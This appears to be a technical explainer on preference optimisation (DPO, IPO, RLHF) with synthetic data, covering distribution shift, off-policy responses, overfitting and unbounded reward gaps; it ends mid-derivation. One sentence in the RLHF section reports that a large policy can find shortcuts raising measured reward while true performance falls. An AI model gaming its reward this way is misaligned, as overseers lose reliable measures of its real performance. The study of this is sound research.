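# Distribution shift and overfitting in preference optimisation on synthetic data

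## Preference optimisation and the data it learns from

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as better, and training shifts the model towards the better one. Developers usually apply it late, once a model can write fluent text and follow instructions, partly because people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. A program or another model can also write the responses, compare them, or do both, which produces synthetic preference data. Such data is inexpensive to produce in bulk, but its text can differ a good deal from what the model being trained would write.

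### Language models and preference pairs

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns those scores into probabilities that sum to one. To generate text, the software draws a token, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

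$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's adjustable parameters and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$. Researchers call this distribution over responses a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the prompt plus the text so far as a state and the next token as an action. Because each state includes the text so far, one unusual token early in a response changes every later state.

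Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given responses, token by token. It needs good responses to train on and cannot mark a response as bad. A preference pair contains a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, so it provides a good response and also marks a bad one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI combined the two kinds of data in InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts, and the preference data covered 33,000. For the preference data, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs.

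Training on such labels requires some account of where they come from. Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

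If the two rewards are equal, the judge is equally likely to pick either response. If they differ by 1, the judge picks the higher-reward response 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation below relies on this.

Assuming that each response has a single score rules out cycles, in which judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The score also has to represent people who disagree, and InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) traces one form of overfitting to using scores in place of preferences.

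### The objective and the DPO loss

One way to use the Bradley–Terry model is to fit a reward model, a network that scores responses, and then train the policy to produce responses that score well. With human labels, this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The reward model is only an approximation, and it is least reliable on text unlike its training data. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) note in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* that a large policy can very quickly find shortcuts that raise its measured reward while its true performance falls.

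The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model that developers usually take at the end of SFT. The KL divergence measures the distance:

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

It is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows as the policy puts weight on responses that are improbable under the reference model. Training then aims to maximise reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, averaged over prompts:

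$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reference policy as a behavioural prior, which keeps optimisation near a model that already produced plausible language. The objective has no separate term for grammar or readability, so only the KL penalty protects them unless the reward also covers them.

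*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can pursue the same objective without training a reward model or running reinforcement learning. Its method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), follows from the objective in four steps.

First, for any fixed reward the objective has an exact solution. Dividing it by $-\beta$ and folding the reward into the logarithm turns the problem into one of minimising the KL divergence between $\pi$ and a particular distribution:

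$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. It is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, but computing it is impractical because it requires summing over every possible response.

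Second, taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of the best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Third, this expression goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both rewards, so it cancels.

Fourth, the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, takes the place of the unknown $\pi^*$, and training looks for the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable. For each pair, that means minimising

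$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta h), \qquad h = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

In the notation of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, $h$ is the log-ratio of the chosen response minus the log-ratio of the rejected one. It measures how far training has shifted the policy towards the chosen response, compared with the reference model. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, $h$ is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. A value of 10 means that the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown about 22,000-fold. Over a response of 100 tokens, this takes an average change of only 0.1 in each token's log-probability.

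Because $h$ is a difference, it can grow when the chosen response becomes more probable or the rejected one becomes less probable. It can also grow when both probabilities fall, if that of the rejected response falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this pattern likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

The larger the coefficient $\beta$, the less the policy has to move from the reference model to fit the labels equally well. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default, and at that setting $h$ must reach 10 before the policy implies a 73% preference for the chosen response. They used 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts, where an $h$ of 2 is enough for the same preference.

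It also affects the size of each update. The gradient raises the log-probability of $y^+$ and lowers that of $y^-$, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, so a pair contributes less to the update as the policy learns to rank it correctly. The original DPO experiments suggest that the weighting matters. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, a simpler baseline that raises one probability and lowers the other without this weight. On Reddit posts, it produced summaries that mostly repeated the word "when". They attributed the collapse to lowering the likelihood of the rejected text without constraint.

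DPO and RLHF have the same optimum only under certain conditions, including that the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences perfectly. They also differ in practice, because the KL divergence in the RLHF objective is an average over responses sampled from the policy, while the DPO loss is computed only on responses in the dataset. DPO affects the probabilities of other responses only indirectly, so its results depend heavily on where the dataset's responses came from.

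### On-policy and off-policy data

Given the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue", the current policy might tend to answer in one short, chatty paragraph. To make an on-policy pair, a developer samples two such answers from the policy and has a judge pick the better one. An off-policy pair might instead come from a larger model that favours headings and bullet points, or from a script that takes a textbook explanation as the chosen response and inserts an error to make the rejected one. Answers that the policy itself wrote a thousand updates ago are also off-policy. The labels could be equally accurate in every case, but the answers differ in how probable they are under the current policy.

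This distinction is easy to confuse with the one between online and offline training, which Zhao and colleagues treat separately. Offline training uses a fixed dataset, while online training keeps collecting new data. On-policy and off-policy describe whether the current policy wrote the responses. *OffSeeker* (2026), on training AI research agents, gives an example of offline training that starts with on-policy data. Its developers had an SFT model attempt each task several times, scored the attempts, and paired the two best with the two worst. After dropping pairs with tied scores, they had a fixed DPO dataset of about 21,000 pairs. The responses are on-policy at the first update because they come from the SFT model that DPO starts from, but they become more off-policy with every step as the policy changes.

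The first DPO experiments used preference data both from the starting policy and from another model. For a test on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations of each of 25,000 review openings from their own SFT model, which was the starting policy. A sentiment classifier labelled all six possible pairs per opening, producing 150,000 synthetic preference pairs. For dialogue, they used a public dataset of 170,000 conversations whose final responses came from an unknown language model. They first ran SFT on the chosen responses so that the reference model would at least give such text a reasonable probability.

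Reinforcement learning samples responses from the policy during training instead of using a fixed set. In a study of Norwegian, Samuel and colleagues took 128 prompts at each step and drew eight responses to each from the policy. Another model graded them, and an update raised the probability of the better ones. Because these stages ran in parallel, the samples lagged the policy by three updates, which is close to on-policy. With this method, text that the policy no longer produces drops out of training, and new faults in its responses are soon graded. DPO on a fixed dataset uses the same pairs however much the policy has changed, but it needs no generation during training and no separate reward model, so it takes considerably less compute and is simpler to run.

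The same loss can be used with responses from different sources. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse a version of DPO that repeatedly samples a batch of pairs from the current policy, obtains labels and updates the policy with the ordinary DPO loss. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, held the loss fixed and changed only the source of the responses to find out how much the source matters by itself.

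### Overfitting, forgetting and loss of fluency

Distribution shift is a difference between the text a model trains on and the text it produces or receives in use. Off-policy responses are one source of it, because the model learns to predict each token after a prefix that something else wrote, but in use it continues from its own prefixes. Zhao and colleagues point out that such training may fail to correct errors that arise only in the model's own text.

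Prompts can shift as well. Rafailov and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and then tested them on news articles. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 judged the DPO policy's summaries better than the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. On news articles, the rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. The human-written summaries also differ between the two datasets, so the shift in prompts may not account for the whole drop.

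Overfitting means that a model keeps improving on its training examples while it stalls or gets worse on new examples of the same kind. A policy trained on preference pairs overfits when it separates chosen from rejected responses ever more confidently in the training set but does not improve on unseen pairs. When OpenAI shuffled all the comparisons for InstructGPT's reward model into one dataset, the model overfit in a single pass because each response appeared in several pairs. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together prevented this. Synthetic datasets often contain the same repetition (each film-review continuation above appears in three pairs), although it may not affect a policy trained with DPO in the same way.

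Whether overfitting is harmful depends on the measure. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the SFT models began to overfit, as measured by held-out loss, after one pass through the data, but that further passes improved human ratings of their responses.

Forgetting is the loss of skills the model learned in earlier training, often on tasks that the new data does not cover. InstructGPT got worse on some public language benchmarks during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI countered this by mixing in updates on the original pretraining text, a form of replay. Adding those updates made little difference to which responses the labellers preferred, so preference ratings alone would have been a poor way to notice the lost skills.

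Fluency is how natural, grammatical and readable a text is, apart from whether it is true or useful. In the Norwegian study, strong results on other abilities did not guarantee fluency. Samuel and colleagues scored eight existing models on reading comprehension, text generation tasks and, with an automatic scorer, fluency in Norwegian. Qwen 2.5 72B came first on both comprehension and generation, with 92.0 and 75.2, but scored only 50.7 for fluency. Llama 3.3 70B was slightly behind it on comprehension, at 90.7, but scored 84.2 for fluency. The scorer is imperfect, but where native speakers agreed on which of two responses was more fluent, it matched them in 85.5% of cases.

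A policy can also do well on the preference pairs without generating good responses. Tang and colleagues found that policies trained on fixed data were better than on-policy ones at telling chosen from rejected responses, but worse at generating responses. They judged generation by win rates under a preference model, which reflect overall quality rather than fluency alone.

A developer who runs DPO on a fixed set of synthetic pairs is therefore training on text that the policy may rarely generate, with a loss that depends only on the gap between the two responses in each pair. Training never samples the policy's own outputs, which can become less capable, less fluent or both even as the policy fits the pairs more closely.

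## How automatic pipelines produce text unlike the model's own

Most synthetic preference pairs come from one of four kinds of pipeline. In the first two, an automatic judge ranks either responses from other models or several samples from the policy, the model to be trained. In the third, a program damages a good response to make a rejected one. In the fourth, a translation system converts responses from another language. The pipeline determines which responses in each pair are off-policy and how far they are from what the policy would write.

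### Four kinds of pipeline

UltraFeedback is a widely used dataset of ranked model responses. Its developers sampled responses to each prompt from four of 17 models, and GPT-4 graded them (Wang, Chen and colleagues, *More is Less*, 2025). Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (*WPO*, 2024) trained on a version with 63,000 pairs. The model they started from wrote none of the responses, so both sides of every pair were off-policy.

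Some developers skip grading and treat a stronger model's response as the chosen one. If the rejected response comes from the model being trained, only the chosen response is off-policy. The same is true when a stronger model edits an answer from the model being trained and the edited version becomes the chosen response. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, used GPT-4V this way to correct sentences that misdescribed an image.

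In the second kind of pipeline, the model supplies both responses. For *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) drew five responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring as a pair. Both responses are on-policy when training begins, but the chosen one can only be as good as the model's best sample. Yang and colleagues add that both responses may contain the same error, in which case the pair can't teach the model to avoid it.

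Deliberate corruption starts from a response that the developers trust, often a reference answer from an existing dataset. A program or model inserts a mistake, such as a mention of an object that isn't in the picture, and the altered copy becomes the rejected response. This copy is off-policy because the policy did not make the mistake. The trusted response is usually off-policy too, although earlier SFT on the same text can make it fairly probable. According to Yang and colleagues, lowering the probability of planted mistakes may do little to prevent the mistakes the policy itself makes.

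Machine translation is common for languages with little preference data. The simplest method translates both responses in each pair of an English dataset, which introduces translationese, the unnatural phrasing that Samuel and colleagues note even professional translators produce. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) tried to use this flaw as a training signal in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*. They translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 languages. They then translated one model's English answers and had a second, multilingual model answer directly in each language. A reward model ranked the two responses, and the translated one lost 91% of the time. Both responses were off-policy for the 8-billion-parameter model they trained.

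### Shifts in responses, labels and prompts

A preference dataset has three components, and each can differ from the conditions in which people will use the model. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, write the probability of an example as a product:

$$P(x)\;P(y_1, y_2 \mid x)\;P(s \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

The factors describe the prompt, the two candidate responses, and the label $s$ that records which response won. Prompts shift when users ask for things, or phrase requests in ways, that the training set doesn't cover. Responses shift when the candidates are unlike the policy's own text. Labels shift when the judge's choices differ from those people would make.

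Correcting one shift leaves the others in place. Sampling both responses from the policy removes the initial shift in responses, but the reward model may still favour long answers and the prompts may still be unrepresentative. Careful human labels on GPT-4's responses would correct the labels but leave the shift in responses. *TPO* protects against changes in the prompts, the labels and the proportions of different groups in the data. It does not address the shift in responses, because it treats the response pairs in the offline dataset as fixed.

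Shifts in labels are hard to see without human judgements. Dang and colleagues compared their reward model with GPT-4 Turbo and found that they agreed on 87.3% of pairs, averaged over 23 languages. Both judges are automatic, so this figure doesn't measure how often either would agree with native speakers. The problem can also grow during training. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* that developers fit a reward model to one set of responses and then use it to grade responses from a policy that keeps changing.

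The multilingual study may also have had a shift in prompts that its tests could not measure. Its training prompts and open-ended test questions were both translated from English, although human editors had corrected the test sets for five languages. Its win rates on these questions therefore don't show how well the model handles questions that people write in languages other than English.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, give a formal model of the shift in responses. They treat the responses to each prompt as a mixture:

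$$P(y \mid x) = \alpha\, Q_0(y \mid x) + \sum_i \beta_i\, Q_i(y \mid x), \qquad \alpha + \sum_i \beta_i = 1$$

Here $Q_0$ is the target distribution of responses that people prefer, and each $Q_i$ is another source, such as a particular language model. The shares $\beta_i$ are unrelated to the DPO coefficient $\beta$. If one response in four comes from the target, $\alpha$ is 0.25.

A classifier estimates the probability $c$ that a response belongs to the target distribution. The odds $c/(1-c)$, adjusted for the amount of data from each source, give the response's weight. With equal amounts of data, a response with $c = 0.8$ gets a weight of 4 and one with $c = 0.2$ gets 0.25. The robust loss uses these weights to set how much each example counts.

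In this model, "shift" means distance from what people prefer rather than from what the policy writes. A poor on-policy sample is therefore outside the target, and an excellent human answer is inside it even if the policy would be very unlikely to write it.

Training the classifier also requires knowing which responses represent the target. Zhu and colleagues labelled each dataset's chosen responses 1 and the others 0, which assumes that the chosen responses come from a single source. UltraFeedback breaks this assumption because several models wrote its chosen responses. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is why their method slightly lowered the win rate of a DPO variant there, from 18.8% to 18.3%.

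### Learning the source instead of the quality

When the chosen and rejected responses in a pair come from different sources, any feature that distinguishes the sources also predicts the label. For example, GPT-4o's responses might open with a certain phrase, use more headings or hedge in a characteristic way. Making these features more probable can reduce a policy's DPO loss, whether or not they improve the response.

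A result in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) explains why. It shows that the policy that minimises the DPO loss is the reference model, adjusted by the ratio of the chosen distribution to the rejected one. If the two responses are independent draws for each prompt, this becomes

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{rejected}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

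Suppose a stock phrase occurs in 20% of chosen responses and 1% of rejected ones, and the two sources are otherwise identical. A response containing the phrase is then 20 times as likely under the chosen source as under the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact optimum multiplies that response's reference probability by $20^{10}$, or about ten trillion, before rescaling. A finite training run moves the model towards this optimum without reaching it. If one model writes both responses, the phrase is equally common in chosen and rejected responses unless the judge favours it.

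*More is Less* tested how much the source of the responses matters for safety training. Wang and colleagues built several datasets from the same 10,000 prompts and ran DPO on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One dataset always paired a chosen response from GPT-4o with a rejected response from the model being trained. Another used only that model's own responses, ranked by a reward model. In the GPT-4o dataset, a linear classifier separated the chosen and rejected responses with almost no overlap, and the DPO loss fell to nearly zero within the first few steps. On the model's own pairs, the classifier's scores overlapped much more and the loss fell gradually.

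They then gave the trained models 100 harmful requests and counted how often GPT-4o gave the response the worst harm rating. Depending on the model, the rate was 30% to 66% after training on the GPT-4o pairs and 1% to 29% after training on self-made pairs. Each model's average score on five general benchmarks varied by no more than two percentage points across all the datasets, so these benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

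The most obvious differences between sources did not explain the result. In a dataset that paired human-chosen responses with the model's own, the rate of harmful responses was 51%. It was 49% after matching average lengths, 60% after removing leftover formatting, and 53% after keeping only pairs with equal relevance scores. With 100 requests, sampling error is around five points, so the two-point changes could be due to chance.

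These results are consistent with the policy having learned to recognise the source, but they don't isolate that effect. The reward model labelled the self-generated responses by comparing their safety, whereas the GPT-4o pairs were labelled by rule. If both models refused a harmful request, the rule still marked one refusal as rejected. Weaker safety labels could therefore explain part of the gap. A cleaner test would label both datasets with the same judge, at equal accuracy.

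Learning to recognise which source a response came from is sometimes useful. Dang and colleagues wanted their policy to avoid translationese, and they acknowledge that in most cases the ranking served as a proxy for whether a response was translated. Such pairs can teach a model to sound less like a translation, but they teach it little about which of two natural answers is more helpful.

### Measuring mismatch with log-probability

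The usual measure of how unfamiliar a response is to a model is its average log-probability per token under the reference model:

$$\bar{\ell}_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Dividing by it matters because every extra token lowers the total probability, so long responses would otherwise always look unfamiliar. Values closer to zero mean more familiar text. Two invented four-token responses show how the calculation works:

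| Response | Token probabilities | Sum of logs | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled from the model | 0.6, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | −1.53 | −0.38 |
| Written elsewhere | 0.6, 0.02, 0.7, 0.8 | −5.00 | −1.25 |

One surprising token causes most of the difference. Researchers often report the same quantity as perplexity, $e^{-\bar{\ell}}$, which is 1.5 and 3.5 in this example.

Even responses from a single source can differ widely in their probability under the model being trained. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) compares two sets of GPT-4 answers to school mathematics problems. Their perplexities under a Mistral model were 2.20 and 5.58, which correspond to average log-probabilities of about −0.79 and −1.72 per token. At those averages, a 100-token answer from the second set would be about $10^{40}$ times less probable than one of the same length from the first. Mistral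 solved 60.0% of test problems after supervised fine-tuning on the lower-perplexity set and 54.7% after fine-tuning on the other.

However, raw perplexities are hard to compare across tasks. On a commonsense question set in the same study, even the more familiar GPT-4 answers had a perplexity of 6.15, higher than that of either mathematics set. In open-ended text, more tokens could reasonably come next, so even a model's own samples can have low probabilities.

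Zhou and colleagues correct for this by dividing each token's probability by $\sum_v \pi(v)^2$, the average probability of a token sampled from the model at that point. If ten tokens are equally likely, each has probability 0.1 and the divisor is also 0.1, giving a ratio of 1. They then take the geometric mean of the ratios over the response. Values near 1 indicate text typical of the model.

*InCo-DPO* reports this measure for two models. Llama 3 8B averaged 1.01 on its own responses and 0.60 on those from Qwen2.5 72B. Gemma 2 9B averaged 0.91 and 0.54. When Gemma rewrote Qwen's responses in its own words, its average rose only to 0.68.

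None of these measures separates unfamiliar wording from unfamiliar content. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model may give one sentence a low probability while giving high probabilities to others with the same meaning. Perplexity then understates how familiar the answer is.

### Why self-made pairs become off-policy

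Guo and colleagues distinguish the initial shift, between the source of the data and the starting policy, from the gradual shift that follows as the policy changes. SFT on the chosen responses, or sampling from the starting policy, addresses only the initial shift.

Suppose a rejected response of 100 tokens has an average log-probability of −0.4 per token under the policy that generated it, and training lowers this to −0.6. The response is now about 500 million times less probable, but its average under the frozen reference model is still −0.4. Tracking the gradual shift therefore requires recomputing the average under the current policy.

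Researchers use different names for these pairs. *InCo-DPO* uses "on-policy" for pairs sampled from the starting model, while *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses "off-policy" for responses generated before training.

### Can DPO learn what the reference model would never write?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that DPO cannot learn at all from some off-policy data. Their paper, *P²-DPO*, studies vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Following Yang and colleagues, they call a response on-policy if $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) > \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Under this definition, a response sampled from the starting model remains on-policy however far training moves the policy.

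They argue that if the reference probability of a chosen response approaches zero while the policy gives it some positive probability, the KL divergence goes to infinity, so it is "mathematically impossible" to learn responses the reference model would never generate. They also argue that the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ goes to infinity as its denominator approaches zero. This would drive the gradient weight, $\sigma(-\beta h)$, to zero, so the policy would learn nothing from the pair.

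The second part fails at the start of training, when the policy is a copy of the reference model. A response with a probability of $10^{-200}$ under one has the same probability under the other. The ratio is therefore 1, both log-ratios in the pair are zero, and the weight is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, the same as for a very likely response. In the argument, the denominator shrinks while the numerator stays fixed, but the two start out equal. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the weight is 0.5 before the first update. They argue that one update raises the log-ratio so much that the weight collapses, while the response remains too improbable to sample.

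This version of the argument is more plausible. Improbable tokens leave more room for the log-probability to rise, so $h$ can grow quickly. If a chosen response goes from a log-probability of −510 to −480 while the rejected one does not change, $h$ is 30, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The chosen response is still practically impossible to sample word for word, but so is an ordinary response that goes from −150 to −120. DPO is useful because changes to one response carry over to others with similar features, an effect missing from the argument.

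The first part depends on a reference probability of exactly zero, which a softmax never gives to any token with a finite score. For any positive reference probability, the KL penalty is finite. Giving a 1% chance to a response with a reference probability of $e^{-500}$ adds about 5 to the KL divergence. For the RLHF objective to favour this at $\beta = 0.1$, the response's reward would have to be about 50 higher than is typical, whereas a gap of 3 already implies a 95% preference. The exact optimum would therefore rarely include such a response, although the objective doesn't rule it out.

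The definition also classifies the model's own text as off-policy unless the threshold $\epsilon$ is extremely small. At an average log-probability of −0.4 per token, a typical 200-token sample from the model has a probability of about $10^{-35}$, so $\epsilon$ would have to be smaller than that. A threshold on the average log-probability per token would avoid this problem.

Experiments also show that models can learn from quite unfamiliar responses. In *InCo-DPO*, training on Qwen's responses raised Gemma's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 47.9% to 65.8%, while training on its own responses raised it to 68.4%. For a Mistral model with little earlier post-training, Qwen's responses worked better than the model's own, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the higher quality of Qwen's responses. The impossibility argument could still hold for responses less probable than Qwen's,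 but then it doesn't apply to much of the synthetic data that developers use.

DPO can make a better answer more probable without making the model's usual mistake rare, especially if that mistake never appears among the rejected responses. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports that a vision-language model's most typical errors remained highly probable after off-policy training.

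## Why the loss overfits a fixed set of pairs

The DPO loss can overfit even if the policy wrote every response in the dataset. When every label for a pair favours the same response, the loss has no minimum at any finite $h$, so training can always lower it by widening the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues described this problem in October 2023, a few months after DPO appeared, and proposed a replacement loss with a finite target for $h$.

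### The infinite reward gap

Suppose many judges compare the same two responses and a share $p$ of them prefer $y^+$. Averaged over their labels, the DPO loss for the pair is

$$-p\,\log\sigma(\beta h) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-\beta h)$$

Its slope with respect to $h$ is $\beta(\sigma(\beta h) - p)$. The loss is therefore lowest where the policy's implied preference, $\sigma(\beta h)$, equals the share of judges who chose $y^+$:

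$$h^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when $h$ is about 13.9. Above that, increasing $h$ raises the loss from the 20% of labels that favour the other response by more than it reduces the loss from the remaining 80%, so gradient descent lowers $h$.

If the judges all prefer the same response, no label stops $h$ from growing. In the Bradley–Terry model, a response that always wins must have an infinitely higher reward, so the best $h$ is infinite and the optimal policy gives the rejected response zero probability. Raising $\beta$ shrinks the best $h$ only when it is finite, so the KL penalty in the original objective no longer limits how far the policy moves.

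A small sample of labels can produce the same result when the true preference is far from unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference of 80% that looks like 100% because the dataset contains only a few labels. The table shows the loss at $\beta = 0.1$ for a pair with one label, and the average loss if 80% of labels favour $y^+$:

| $h$ | Loss with one label | Average loss with an 80/20 split |
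|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.513 |
| 13.9 | 0.223 | 0.500 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 1.007 |

With one label, the loss keeps falling as $h$ grows but never reaches zero. At $h = 50$ the loss is almost zero, but the policy implies a 99.3% preference when the true figure is 80%. Its loss on fresh labels for the same pair would be higher than before training. One label in five would favour the worse response, and the loss would then push just as hard in the wrong direction. Collecting more labels helps only gradually, because five judges would still all agree on such a pair about 33% of the time, and ten judges about 11%.

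Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for a whole dataset in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy can set each response's probability separately. Under these assumptions, minimising the loss drives $h$ to infinity for every pair, whatever the value of $\beta$. Real policies can't adjust each response separately, but Fisch and colleagues argue that the assumptions are more realistic than they seem, because datasets usually contain only one or a few labels per pair while policies can have billions of parameters. In their account, $\beta$ can slow this divergence but can't prevent it.

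RLHF has the same weakness in principle, since its reward model would also need an infinite gap to fit a unanimous label. In practice, developers regularise the reward model, which keeps the gaps finite. If the fitted gap is 3, the best policy has an $h$ of 30 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 6 at $\beta = 0.5$, so the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the learned reward model as an important source of regularisation that DPO removes.

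### Why automatic labels make this worse

Human judges disagree, so collecting more human labels for the same pair would eventually reveal that 80% of judges prefer one response, rather than 100%. Collecting more automatic labels often doesn't reveal this kind of split. A reward model computes a fixed score for each response, so it picks the same winner every time a developer runs it. The gap between the two scores may show that the pair was close, but converting the scores into "chosen" and "rejected" discards that information. A language model that samples its verdicts can give different verdicts on the same pair, but the pipeline only records this variation if it collects more than one verdict and keeps them all.

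In some pipelines, $p$ is 1 by construction, because GPT-4o's response is always the chosen one or a deliberately corrupted copy is always the rejected one. The label may well be correct, since a planted error usually makes a response worse. But knowing which response is better doesn't justify giving the other one zero probability regardless of how much weight the developer puts on staying near the reference model.

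Using each response in several pairs doesn't necessarily prevent overfitting either. In the film-review data described earlier, all six pairs from an opening matched the classifier's ranking. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested a smaller case with three responses, where A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. They trained a policy over these three responses for 18,000 steps, with ten random seeds. DPO ended up giving all the probability to A at every regularisation strength they tried. Contradictory labels, such as a cycle in which C beats A, would have given the loss a finite minimum.

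*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes the same process one update at a time, using a simplified analysis. A gradient step raises a response's probability whenever the response's win rate in the dataset exceeds the win rate implied by the policy. A response that appears once and wins has a win rate of 1 in the dataset, and the policy's implied rate is always below 1, so every further step raises the response's probability. The analysis ignores the effects of other examples, which can reverse this increase in a real model.

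### The IPO loss

The replacement loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO), comes from changing what the policy maximises. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues start from a general objective in which the policy's responses compete against responses from a fixed distribution $\mu$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi(P(y \succ y'))\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

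The function $\Psi$ assigns a value to each win probability. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, and the Bradley–Terry model holds, this objective has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. Log-odds have no upper limit and put great weight on differences near certainty. Raising a win probability from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, slightly more than raising it from 50% to 90%.

IPO uses the win probability itself, so $\Psi(p) = p$. A response's reward is then its average chance of beating a response from $\mu$, written $P(y \succ \mu)$, which can't exceed 1. The rest of the derivation resembles that of DPO. The exact solution is

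$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y \succ \mu)/\beta}$$

For two responses, taking the difference of their log-ratios removes the normalising factor:

$$h^*(y,y') = \frac{P(y \succ \mu) - P(y' \succ \mu)}{\beta}$$

Both win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so $h^*$ can never exceed $1/\beta$. If the win probabilities were known, training could minimise the squared difference between $h$ and $h^*$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that a recorded label, 1 if $y$ wins and 0 if it loses, can replace the difference between the two win probabilities. This changes the average loss only by a constant.

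Each pair then enters the loss in both orders. With the chosen response first, the target for $h$ is $1/\beta$. With the rejected response first, the sign of $h$ flips and its target is zero. Averaging the two squared errors gives

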